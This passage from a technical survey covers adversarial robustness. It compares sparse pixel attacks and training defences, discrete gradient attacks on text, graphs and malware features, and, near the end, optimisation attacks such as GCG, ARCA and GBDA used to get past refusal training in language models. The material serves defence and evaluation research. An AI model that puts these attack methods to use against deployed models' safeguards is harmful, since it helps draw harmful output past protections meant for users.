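| PGD0, TRADES | 90.0 | 61.1 | 24.1 | 4.9 | 27.3 | 37.9 | 4.5 |
| Sparse-PGD | 84.5 | 78.0 | 52.1 | 36.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 36.2 |
| Sparse-PGD, TRADES | 89.8 | 86.1 | 69.9 | 61.8 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 61.7 |

Both PGD0-trained networks did worse under the suite than all ten networks trained against L∞, L2 or L1 attacks in the same comparison. Those ten kept between 4.9% and 16.9% accuracy. Training with a weak sparse attack therefore gave less protection against sparse attacks than training with a good attack under a different norm. Maini and colleagues' L1-trained network had failed in the same way.

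The failure also occurs on larger images. On ImageNet-100 with 200 changed pixels, a PGD0-trained network kept 1.8% accuracy under the suite. On photographs of traffic signs with 600 changed pixels, such a network had 37.6% accuracy under Sparse-RS and 0.0% under Sparse-PGD. The gradient attack was thus much more effective than random search on the traffic signs, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result.

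### A better training attack

Training on Sparse-PGD made the networks far more robust to every attack in the table. Against the suite, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 36.2% with ordinary adversarial training and from 4.5% to 61.7% with TRADES.

The first network's accuracy was still 39 points higher under either version of Sparse-PGD, at about 75%, than under the suite. With TRADES the gap was 20 points. Sparse-RS alone accounts for nearly all of the gap, which remained even though Sparse-PGD ran for 10,000 iterations in these tests, compared with only 20 in training.

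Zhong and Liu attribute this gradient masking to the non-convex shape of the L0 set, because projecting onto it often sends the attack in a different direction from the gradient. That can't be the whole explanation, since the set is the same for every network, yet Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS by seven points on an L1-trained network and lost to it by 39 here. Training on Sparse-PGD probably also made this network's gradients less useful to that attack.

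Training on Sparse-RS isn't practical because the attack is weak in short runs. Zhong and Liu got only trivial robustness when they trained on it with 20 iterations. The attack's success rate was still rising even at 10,000 iterations, so a longer run would further lower the accuracies in the table.

### What changed for training

Zhong and Liu adapted Sparse-PGD for training in four ways. They tested three of them separately on the TRADES network, and each made a difference of at least ten points under the suite.

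- **Iterations.** The attack runs for 20 iterations per image.
- **Gradient variant.** Each batch of images uses the projected or the unprojected version, chosen at random. Training on only one of them gave 41.5% or 39.4% accuracy, and switching every five epochs gave 51.5%, compared with 61.7% for the random choice.
- **Pixel limit.** The training attack may change 120 pixels, six times the limit in testing. Training with the test limit of 20 gave 34.0%, and training with 200 pixels gave 55.5%.
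- **Reinitialisation.** The attack draws new pixel scores after ten rounds without a change of pixels, where the test version waits for three. In a run of 20 rounds, frequent restarts leave little time to improve any one choice. Waiting for only three rounds gave 51.7%.

The results for the gradient variants fit the idea, from L1 training, that a network overfits to attacks that are too uniform. Switching variants every five epochs uses the two about equally often, as random choice does, but it gives the network several epochs to adapt to one variant. The larger pixel limit is similar to the approach in Fast-EG-l1, which trains at twice the test radius.

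### Patches inside the pixel limit

Another experiment in the same paper shows that 61.7% is too high. Zhong and Liu adapted their suite to patches, where the attacker places small squares on the image and recolours the pixels inside them. Two 3 × 3 squares cover at most 18 pixels, so the 20-pixel limit also allows every such change, and the strongest 20-pixel attack must do at least as much harm as the strongest attack with two patches.

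Yet the patch attack reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 46.7%, 15 points lower than under the attack that could choose any 20 pixels. The unrestricted attack must have missed harmful changes on many images, probably because it had far more options to search. There are about 400,000 ways to place two such squares on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels.

On ImageNet-100 the difference is much larger. A network trained on Sparse-PGD kept 61.2% accuracy when the suite could change any 200 pixels. Two 10 × 10 squares, which cover at most 200 pixels, reduced it to 10.0%. Most of the network's apparent robustness was therefore false, even though the suite combined three attacks, including a gradient-free one.

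The patches were within the training threat set, which allowed changes to 120 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,200 on ImageNet-100. The training attack evidently produced too few tightly clustered changes for the network to learn to resist them. Zhong and Liu instead read the patch results as a sign that adversarial training doesn't protect against kinds of change absent from training.

The step size may also matter. For patches, the attack changes each colour value by 0.0125 per step, a twentieth of the 0.25 it uses for scattered pixels. When Zhong and Liu tried the longer step with a single 5 × 5 patch, the TRADES network's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 58.1%. For scattered pixels, they had compared step sizes on a network trained with Fast-EG-l1, where the choice changed accuracy by one or two points. Shorter steps might make the scattered-pixel attack stronger on L0-trained networks too.

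### Why one-step training collapses

Training with twenty attack steps per image is slow. On one graphics processor, it took more than five hours for CIFAR-10 and about 325 hours for ImageNet-100. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) tried a single step instead. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack fell from 36.2% to 0.0% with ordinary adversarial training and from 61.7% to 31.0% with TRADES.

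The collapse to zero is catastrophic overfitting, but it doesn't start suddenly as it typically does in L∞ training. Accuracy on unaltered images swings up and down throughout training, and the network classifies the attacked training images more accurately than the originals.

The cause also differs. Under L∞, the single step jumps over harmful changes closer to the original image, so scaling the step down can reveal them. Zhong and colleagues tried this on a collapsed L0 network by multiplying each one-step change by a factor between 0 and 1.

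| Share of the one-step change applied | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 77.5 | 69.8 | 69.1 | 80.4 | 88.0 | 90.4 |

No scaling brought accuracy below 69.1%, although Sparse-AutoAttack brought it to 0.0%. The two attacks changed almost entirely different pixels, so methods that correct the step size don't help. GradAlign, for example, also ended at 0.0%.

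At full strength, the attack raised accuracy by 13 points. This may be because the attacker uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and the network learns to infer the label from the changed pixels.

Allowing more pixels in training helps a little, because the one-step attack then changes more of the pixels that the strong attack would choose. But it also makes training less stable. With 120 pixels, the one-step network's accuracy was 32.5% on unaltered images and still 0% under the attack suite.

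### The roughness of the loss surface

Zhong and colleagues argue that a rough loss surface makes the collapse worse. The surface in question is the worst-case loss as a function of the network's weights. Suppose a small update moves the weights from θ₁ to θ₂, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst changes before and after. If the network's outputs are smooth enough, the gradient of the worst-case loss changes by at most

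A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4C

where A, B and C are constants that depend on the network. The first term vanishes as the update gets smaller, but the second need not. A tiny update can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one, and the gradient that guides training then jumps.

The possible size of the jump depends on how far apart two allowed changes can be. When an L0 attack can change 120 pixels, or 360 colour values, two changes can be 720 apart in L1 distance. Zhong and colleagues give corresponding distances of 24, 1 and 193 for the usual L1, L2 and L∞ training radii. The first two are too low, because two points in an L1 ball of radius 24 can be 48 apart, and an L2 distance of 1 spread evenly over 3,072 values is an L1 distance of about 55. Even with these corrections, the L0 figure is by far the largest.

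Measurements by Zhong and colleagues support this. They compared the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the one-step attack's perturbation and at a stronger attack's perturbation. When only one pixel could change, the two gradients differed by 15.8 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for networks trained in the other three norms.

But the bound can't explain that result. Two one-pixel changes differ in at most six colour values, so their L1 distance is at most 6, a smaller maximum than for any of the other norms. The comparison is also confounded, because only the L0 network had collapsed out of the four. Its rough surface could be a result of the collapse as well as a cause.

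A test with 20 steps is somewhat better evidence, since it compares two L0 networks. The usual training attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, which keeps the gradients from growing too large. Without this early stop, 20-step training also collapsed and the gradients grew, so 20 steps alone are not enough to prevent the failure.

### Smoothing the loss

Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss surface in two ways. First, they use soft labels, which give a probability for each class instead of treating one class as certain. Self-adaptive training, an existing method, builds these labels from a running average of the network's past predictions. In their analysis, soft labels limit how fast the loss can change with the weights.

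The second is a trade-off loss, which mixes the loss on the unaltered image with the loss on the attacked one:

(1 − α) · L(x) + α · max over δ of L(x + δ)

With α = 0.75, the term in the bound that depends on ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ shrinks by a quarter. TRADES combines both ideas by including the loss on the unaltered image and using the prediction for that image as a soft label for the attacked one. They also tried N-FGSM, which here changes a random set of pixels before the attack begins.

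The next table shows accuracy (%) under Sparse-AutoAttack for one-step training on CIFAR-10, again with 20 pixels. The last row uses a version of TRADES in which the attack maximises the difference between the two predictions instead of the cross-entropy.

| One-step training | Alone | With random noise | With self-adaptive labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 29.3 | 43.8 |
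| Trade-off loss | 2.6 | 17.5 | 30.3 | 39.2 |
| TRADES | 31.0 | 46.9 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| TRADES, attack on the predictions | 55.4 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 62.6 |

The best combination, called Fast-LS-l0, reached 63.0%, slightly above the 61.7% from 20-step TRADES. Training took 50 minutes instead of five and a half hours. The same additions raised 20-step TRADES to 65.5%. In both cases, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.8% to about 82%.

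Smoothness as their theory defines it isn't sufficient. Their theorem covers any soft label, but ordinary label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small probability, left accuracy at 0.0%. The trade-off loss alone barely helped. The labels that worked came from the network's own predictions, so they carry information about each image that smoothed labels don't.

The remedies also narrowed the gap between the results of the gradient attacks and random search. On the 20-step TRADES network, accuracy was 20 points higher under the better version of Sparse-PGD than under Sparse-RS. On the Fast-LS-l0 network, the difference was less than two points (67.2% and 65.4%), which suggests much less gradient masking.

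Testing with one attack can overstate robustness even when other attacks give similar accuracy. On small traffic-sign images with 12 changed pixels, the Fast-LS-l0 network kept 74.4% accuracy against each version of Sparse-PGD and 75.2% against Sparse-RS, but 63.2% against the three together, because each attack missed many images that another one broke. Zhong and colleagues leave patches to future work, so the figures for their networks may be too high for the same reason as the earlier 61.7%.

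### Certificates as lower bounds

A certificate gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, classify thousands of copies of an image, each with all but k random pixels blanked out, and take a vote. If an attacker changes ρ of the image's d pixels, most copies may contain none of the changed pixels, and no class's share of the vote can move by more than 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a CIFAR-10 image with k = 25 and ρ = 20, this limit is 39%, so a class with over 89% of the vote must keep its majority. With k = 50 the limit is 64%, so no majority can be guaranteed. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports the nearest measured figure. Ablation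 with k = 25 certified 13.28% of CIFAR-10 images against any change to 25 pixels, while classifying 68.28% of unaltered images correctly. For five pixels, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, certified 63.6%, and they proved that ablation can't certify more without further assumptions about the underlying classifier. These guarantees cover only the voting classifiers, so the worst-case accuracy of Zhong and Liu's TRADES network at 20 pixels could be anywhere from 0% to 46.7%. The gap between the bounds is wide even when both apply to the same classifier. For the median MNIST image, Levine and Feizi certified robustness to changes in 8 pixels, while the Pointwise Attack needed to change 31 to succeed.

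## Gradient attacks on words, tokens and binary features

An attack that changes a few pixels can still adjust their colours gradually, but an attack on text must either swap a word or leave it alone. Attacks on text, binary features or graphs therefore need a way to use the gradient to choose between discrete changes.

Gradient attacks can miss many harmful changes. In one experiment small enough for researchers to try every allowed change, a sentiment classifier kept 74.9% accuracy under a gradient attack but only 25.8% in the worst case.

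### Three discrete threat sets

A common threat set for text consists of synonym swaps. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021), the attacker may replace up to a fixed share of the words, usually 10% or 20%, with synonyms from a dictionary. A filter removes swaps that don't fit the context, such as "similar" for "like" where "like" is a verb. If every word of a 20-word review has five usable synonyms, swapping up to four words gives about 3.2 million versions of the review.

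A malware classifier may represent a program as a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it calls a particular function. An attacker can often change a 0 to a 1 by adding code that does nothing, while changing a 1 to a 0 might break the program. The threat set then contains every way to add at most k missing features. With 1,000 missing features and k = 10, there are about 2.7 × 10²³ ways.

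Graphs consist of nodes joined by edges, such as research papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node partly from its neighbours, so an attacker can change the result by adding or deleting edges. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) represents such an attack by a vector s with one entry per pair of nodes, or 499,500 entries for a graph with 1,000 nodes. An entry of 1 adds an edge between the pair if there is none and deletes the edge if there is one. The sum of the entries may not exceed ε.

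*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to DNA, where several three-letter codes can stand for the same amino acid. Swapping one of these codes for another changes the sequence but not the protein it encodes.

In each of these sets, the allowed points are too far apart for a small step to get from one to another. Networks receive a word as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position for that word and 0 everywhere else. With a vocabulary of two words, PGD might move (1, 0) to (1, 0.3). The nearest allowed point is still (1, 0), so the projection undoes the step and the next round starts from the same place, much as PGD0 gets stuck on the same pixels. A step long enough to reach the other word relies on the gradient being accurate over the whole distance between them.

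### Scoring every swap with one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, accept that long step and use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap. For a swap from word or character a to b, the estimate is

predicted rise in loss = ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a = g · (e_b − e_a)

Here x_a and x_b are the entries for a and b in the one-hot vector. The network's first layer turns each word into a list of numbers called a word vector, written e_a or e_b. g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vector at that position. The two forms are equal because this layer is linear. For a malware feature that changes from 0 to 1, the estimate is that feature's entry in the gradient.

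HotFlip scores all the swaps with one forward pass and one backward pass. Trying each swap separately on a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 13,800 forward passes. To make several changes, HotFlip applies a promising swap, computes a new gradient and repeats. It also uses beam search, which keeps several partly changed texts at once so that one poor early choice matters less.

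HotFlip succeeded on 98.16% of articles against a character-level news classifier, changing 4.18% of the characters on average under a limit of 10%. Swapping whole words was much harder. With strict rules to preserve meaning and grammar, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 one- or two-word attacks on a sentiment classifier, or 2% of the sentences it normally classified correctly. The rules leave few swaps to choose from, so this low rate may not be a good measure of how well the gradient ranks them.

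The estimate becomes less reliable as the distance between the two word vectors grows. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, the error is at most

(M/2) · ‖e_b − e_a‖²

As with whole-pixel swaps, smaller steps can't reduce this error, because the vocabulary fixes the distance between two words. Common network components also put kinks in the loss, so the bound may not hold.

Words that look alike or mean the same can have representations that are far apart. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that changing "local" to "loral" moved the word's representation close to those of "moral" and "coral". Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, attribute the poor results of attacks that rely on a linear estimate of the loss to the distances between synonyms and to kinks in the loss.

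They compared three attacks on a convolutional text classifier, each of which could replace up to 20% of the words. The first chose replacements by the linear estimate. The second, greedy search, ran the network on candidate swaps and kept the best one each round. The third, their own, used the size of the gradient to select up to five words, then ran the network to choose the replacements. The table shows the percentage of texts on which each attack succeeded.

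| Task | Linear estimate | Greedy search | Gradient picks words, network tests replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news detection | 12.8 | 28.4 | 45.4 |
| Spam filtering | 3.4 | 24.9 | 45.3 |
| Restaurant and shop reviews | 9.1 | 45.0 | 55.9 |

The combined attack also took about a quarter as long as greedy search. Part of its lead comes from the test set-up, because Lei and colleagues left some random noise on in the network during the attacks. That noise can hide the gain from a single swap more easily than the gain from five. The linear estimate's poor results are harder to attribute to the set-up, because all three attacks chose from the same lists of replacements.

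### Relaxing the choice and rounding at the end

A relaxation avoids the long step by giving each candidate word a weight, with the weights summing to 1. The network receives the weighted average of the word vectors, so a gradient attack can adjust the weights smoothly. At the end, the attack has to turn the weights back into real words, which can undo all its progress.

Suppose word A is at t = 0, word B is at t = 1, and the loss at a mixture of them is 4t(1 − t). Gradient ascent with small steps moves to the midpoint from anywhere on the line. The relaxed attack therefore reaches a loss of 1, but rounding to either word gives a loss of 0. A linear estimate is also wrong, because the slope at A is 4, which gives an estimated increase of 4 in the loss from replacing A with B, when the true change is 0.

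If a third word, C, has a loss of 0.5, it is the worst allowed choice. An attack that has settled on the mixture of A and B would miss it.

The false peak exists because the loss curves downwards between A and B. If the loss were a straight line or curved upwards, it would be highest at one of the two words, and rounding to that word would not lower it. A network's loss is not guaranteed to have either shape, because networks train on real words, which makes mixtures unfamiliar inputs.

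Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, use random noise to keep the mixtures closer to real words. Their attack, GBDA, stores a score θⱼ for each word j at each position. It then draws weights from a distribution called the Gumbel-softmax:

weight of word j = exp((θⱼ + uⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((θₖ + uₖ)/T)

The uⱼ are random numbers, drawn afresh each time, and T is the temperature. At a low temperature, one word usually gets nearly all the weight, so in the two-word example most draws would land near A or B. A draw at t = 0.01 has a loss of only about 0.04. The false peak has much less influence, but the weights also change very little in response to most small changes in the scores, which makes the gradient less useful for the search.

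GBDA finishes by drawing real texts and testing them until one fools the network or GBDA reaches a limit. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some draws can fail even when the search succeeds on the relaxed problem. The method still worked well on ordinary classifiers. On news articles, it reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 95.1% to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for an earlier attack that didn't use gradients. But the two attacks didn't search the same threat set, because GBDA penalises changes in meaning and loss of fluency without setting a hard limit on them.

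For graphs, Xu and colleagues let each entry of s take any value from 0 to 1 and run PGD. Their projection is the same as l1-APGD's exact L1 projection for an image whose pixels all start at 0.

The attack then uses each entry as the probability of flipping that pair, draws 20 graphs, and keeps the most harmful one within the limit. If the entries add up to ε, a draw flips ε pairs on average, so up to about half the draws may exceed the limit and be discarded.

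Relaxation worked better than greedy search in their tests, which allowed flips equal to 5% of the existing edges in Cora and Citeseer, two networks of research papers. On Cora, the share of misclassified papers rose from 18.2% to 25.2% under greedy search and 28.0% under PGD. On Citeseer, it rose from 28.9% to 34.6% under greedy search and 36.0% under PGD, or 37.1% when PGD used the Carlini–Wagner loss. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) also describes gradient methods on the relaxed problem as much better than greedy ones.

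Graphs may suit relaxation better than text does. A graph network combines information from neighbouring nodes, so an edge with half the usual weight may have roughly half the usual effect, whereas an equal mix of two words has no comparably natural meaning.

### Greedy search and diminishing returns

Greedy search often works well against undefended networks. Kuleshov and colleagues used a beam-search version on a network that distinguishes real mouse genes from scrambled ones. The attack reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9% by replacing 9–10% of the DNA letters, without altering the encoded proteins. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) reduced the accuracy of character-based text classifiers to the level of random guessing by changing only five characters.

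These results don't show how close the attack came to the worst case. Lei and colleagues prove that finding the worst case is NP-hard even for some simple classifiers, so no known method can do it efficiently for every input. But greedy search is guaranteed to come fairly close under one condition.

Let f(S) be the highest score for a chosen wrong class that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular if changes have diminishing returns. Adding a word i to a small set X must then help at least as much as adding it to any larger set Y that contains X:

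f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)

Suppose the attacker may change m words. The best m words would together close the whole gap between the current score and the highest reachable one. With diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one word closes 1/m of it. Greedy search picks the word with the largest gain and therefore closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap in every round. After m rounds, the remaining share is at most

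(1 − 1/m)ᵐ ≤ 1/e

Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. With three words, the guarantee is 19/27, or about 70%.

Even with this guarantee, greedy search may fail to fool the classifier. If the wrong class starts at a score of 0.1 and the best attack would raise it to 0.6, greedy search is only certain to reach about 0.42. In a two-class problem with a threshold of 0.5, an evaluator could wrongly count the text as robust. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can compute f(S), which means finding the best combination of replacements for all the words in S. Practical greedy attacks usually keep their earlier replacements and search only for the next one.

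Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two restricted kinds of network:

- A convolutional network with one layer that looks at separate, non-overlapping groups of words and keeps each filter's largest response. Its output weights can't be negative, and the attacker may only use replacements that don't lower any filter's response.
- A recurrent network, which reads words in order, with a single hidden unit. Its weights on the hidden unit must be positive, and its activation function must never decrease and must flatten out as its input grows.

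The recurrent network attacked in the experiments had 512 hidden units, so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof for convolutional networks also leaves out the random noise present in the comparison of attacks.

Without diminishing returns, greedy search can fail completely. If two swaps fool the network together but have no effect separately, greedy search has no basis for choosing either one. Ivgi and Berant illustrate a milder case with a film review that a classifier should label positive. The best first swap lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.60 and the second-best lowers it to 0.65, but only the second-best leads to sentences at 0.45 and 0.40, which fool the classifier. Greedy search misses these sentences because it makes the best first swap and never backtracks. Ivgi and Berant's attack keeps a list of the sentences it has scored, so it can return to a promising one when its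 current path stops improving.

### Measurements against a known worst case

When a threat set is small enough, researchers can try every input in it and measure exactly what an attack misses. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) did this for small convolutional networks. The attacker could replace up to three words with synonyms or make up to three typos in a sentence from a film review, and could make up to two typos in a news article. A typo could replace each letter with only one other, from a neighbouring key on the keyboard.

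The short sentence "you 've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so there are 26 ways to make one typo, 325 ways to make two and 2,600 ways to make three, for a total of 2,951 altered sentences. The largest set of altered sentences for a film-review sentence had 1,436,026 members with typos but 5,136 with synonyms.

The table compares accuracy (%) under HotFlip with accuracy under an exhaustive search of all allowed changes. Verifiable training reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on inputs found by an attack.

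| Allowed changes | Training | HotFlip | Every allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, three typos | Ordinary | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Film reviews, three typos | On HotFlip attacks | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Film reviews, three typos | Verifiable | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews, three synonyms | Ordinary | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Film reviews, three synonyms | On HotFlip attacks | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Film reviews, three synonyms | Verifiable | 77.2 | 76.5 |
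| News, two typos | Ordinary | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| News, two typos | On HotFlip attacks | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| News, two typos | Verifiable | 87.1 | 87.1 |

On film reviews with typos, HotFlip gave an accuracy 49 points too high for the network trained against it. In the "a million times" example, changing "seen" to "sern" turned a negative prediction positive, but HotFlip did not find this change. Trying all 26 single typos would have found it.

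The gap was only about two points with synonyms, where there were far fewer combinations to search. But the number of combinations isn't the only factor, since HotFlip overstated the HotFlip-trained network's accuracy by only four points on news articles, which had up to 260,282 altered versions. Two typos change only a small part of an article, so there may have been fewer harmful combinations for HotFlip to miss.

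Verifiable training uses a relaxation without rounding it. Huang and colleagues enclose all the altered sentences in a continuous region, then track the lowest and highest values that each unit in the network could take there. In the two-word example, this region includes the midpoint, so the bound on the loss would be at least 1, which overstates the danger. A false peak like this misleads an attacker, but it only makes robustness harder to prove, because no real sentence can have a loss above the bound.

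These results don't directly contradict the universality claim, because exhaustive search isn't a first-order attack. But they show that a network can resist a gradient attack on three times as many inputs as it resists the worst-case change, even when the threat set is small enough to search completely.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, built a similar test for language models to see whether existing text attacks were strong enough to judge models trained to refuse harmful requests. They used GPT-2, an older model without such training, and harmless target outputs. For each test, they first used brute force to find an output that the model produced for only about one in a million possible inputs, which guaranteed that a solution existed. An attack passed if it found any input in the same search space that led to that output.

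The tests covered searches over 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Carlini and colleagues tried GBDA and ARCA, an attack that builds on HotFlip's linear estimate. They also let the attacks use more tokens than the known solution needed. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 11.1 | 3.1 |
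| Twice as many | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Five times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Ten times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 |

Since about one input in a million works, a million random guesses would solve roughly 63% of the tests. ARCA solved 11.1%, though it presumably ran the model far fewer times. GBDA solved only 3.1%, although it almost always succeeded against BERT on news articles. Many small changes to a text may fool an ordinary classifier, and an attack needs to find only one. The GPT-2 tests have very few solutions, so they better measure whether an attack can find rare failures.

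In the same paper, both text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid harmful output. PGD on images succeeded every time against four models that accept images and text. The image attack could change the image without limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discreteness. Still, Carlini and colleagues concluded that failed text attacks weren't evidence of robustness and conjectured that a better text attack would succeed.

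In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) express a network's computations as linear constraints with some binary variables. A standard solver can then find an input that breaks a given rule, or prove that none exists, without necessarily trying every input, although it may take a very long time. They applied this to an image-captioning network after a gradient attack had little success, because it was unclear whether the network was robust or the attack was weak.

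### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks on language models rely less on the gradient. Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), now a standard baseline, in 2023, soon after Carlini and colleagues made their conjecture. GCG uses HotFlip's estimate only to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on some of them and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. Gradient-guided Random Search does much the same with pixels.

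An attack that uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate swaps doesn't need the exact gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) estimates the gradient from the model's internal activations, which avoids the backward pass, and still uses the real loss to choose the final swap.

GCG can get stuck even though it checks the real loss. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searched for texts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The starting text strongly affected whether GCG succeeded, and parallel searches often ended with very different losses. The paper's method therefore begins with a gradient-free beam search, then chooses with equal probability between gradient-guided swaps and swaps that are likely under the language model. It also develops several separate groups of texts to avoid getting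 stuck on one poor solution. It outperformed GCG. The starting text may matter less for attacking a model, which is a different task from activating a feature.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) searches for the responses that a reward model, which scores text for use in training, rates highest or lowest. The original GCG tended to loop when these responses were only two to five tokens long, and later modifications to GCG were especially important for these searches.

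*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) finds the true worst case when an attacker can delete any existing edge of a graph. For added edges, it considers only a small random sample (one possible new edge per node when classifying nodes), because a larger set makes the computation much slower. Attacks such as the one by Xu and colleagues can choose from every missing edge, so it is still unknown how far they fall short of the worst case in that larger set.

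In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison with a known optimum. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on random sequences of two symbols. They then searched for prompts whose continuations scored highly on some measure, such as correctly matched brackets. Their method adjusts a probability distribution over prompts and rounds it to a single prompt at the end, so it is a form of relaxation.

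On one of the two transformers, a version of this method found the best possible six-symbol prompt for the bracket task in every run, and the method clearly outperformed GCG at that prompt length. There are only 64 six-symbol prompts, few enough to try them all. GCG did as well or better on the other transformer, and on the bracket task with 50-symbol prompts.

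## Training on relaxed attacks and testing on real discrete changes

Searching for harmful word swaps at every training step is slow. Many researchers instead run a gradient attack on the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the words, and train the network on the altered vectors, even though no real text could produce them. This often protects against real text attacks with a fraction of the computation, but new attacks keep exposing failures that earlier tests missed. With one training method, at least one attack drew a harmful answer from a language model on 5% of requests in a 2025 test and 75% in a 2026 test.

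### A small ball with one word in it

In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the attacker may move each token's word vector a short distance in any direction, so PGD works as it does on an image. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used an L2 radius of 5% to 10% of the average word vector length.

A ball that small rarely reaches another token. Two vectors of length r at an angle φ are 2r · sin(φ/2) apart. For vectors of average length, a ball with a radius of 5% of that length contains a second token only if the angle between the two vectors is at most 2.9 degrees, or 5.7 degrees for a radius of 10%. Perpendicular vectors are 1.41r apart, 28 times the smaller radius. Lei and colleagues pointed out that even synonyms can be far apart.

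Real attacks may also add tokens to a request, which the ball doesn't allow at any radius. The training threat set and the real one therefore usually share little beyond the unaltered text.

The ball still contains many harmful points. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that successful attacks on word vectors barely changed the vectors' length or direction. These attacks nearly always succeeded against every defence tested, except when the attacker could control only some of the numbers in each vector. A model can therefore resist real text attacks fairly well and still fail against a continuous attack that stays very close to the original text.

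Relaxations for binary features and graphs let each entry take any value from 0 to 1, so the relaxed set contains every real change. If training kept the loss low everywhere in that set, the loss would also be low for every real program or graph. Huang and colleagues used a similar containing region in their verifiable training for text. An attack doesn't guarantee that the loss is low throughout the set, and the point it returns may have fractional values that no real program could have.

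A trainer can round the relaxed point before using it, but the result depends on the rounding rule. Suppose a relaxed attack on a malware classifier sets ten missing features to 0.4 each. Rounding at 0.5 returns all ten to 0, so the network trains on the unaltered program. Setting each feature to 1 independently with probability 0.4 instead adds four features on average, with only a 0.6% chance of adding none. The added features vary from draw to draw.

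### A theory of why the protection might transfer

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied a simplified transformer that sees N solved examples of a regression problem and has to predict the next answer. In training, the attacker moves the vectors that represent the examples by up to ε. In testing, the attacker changes the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ. Fu and Wang prove that the error under the second attack is at most of the order

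(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. For a given matrix, a larger training radius lowers the bound, so training on changed vectors can help protect against changed inputs.

The result doesn't cover the step from continuous to discrete changes, because the inputs in this model are continuous and the test attacker can change them by any small amount. The formula for the trained model's prediction also suggests an unwelcome reason for the lower bound. For a given embedding matrix, the prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows, whatever the examples are. A model that ignores its input is hard to attack but not very useful, and language models that refuse too many requests have a similar problem.

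### Text classifiers trained on synonym swaps

Ivgi and Berant compared continuous and discrete training on SST-2 (short sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole reviews) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a paragraph). With swaps limited to 10% of the words, an average SST-2 sentence had about 28 allowed versions, and an average IMDB review had about 10⁶⁴.

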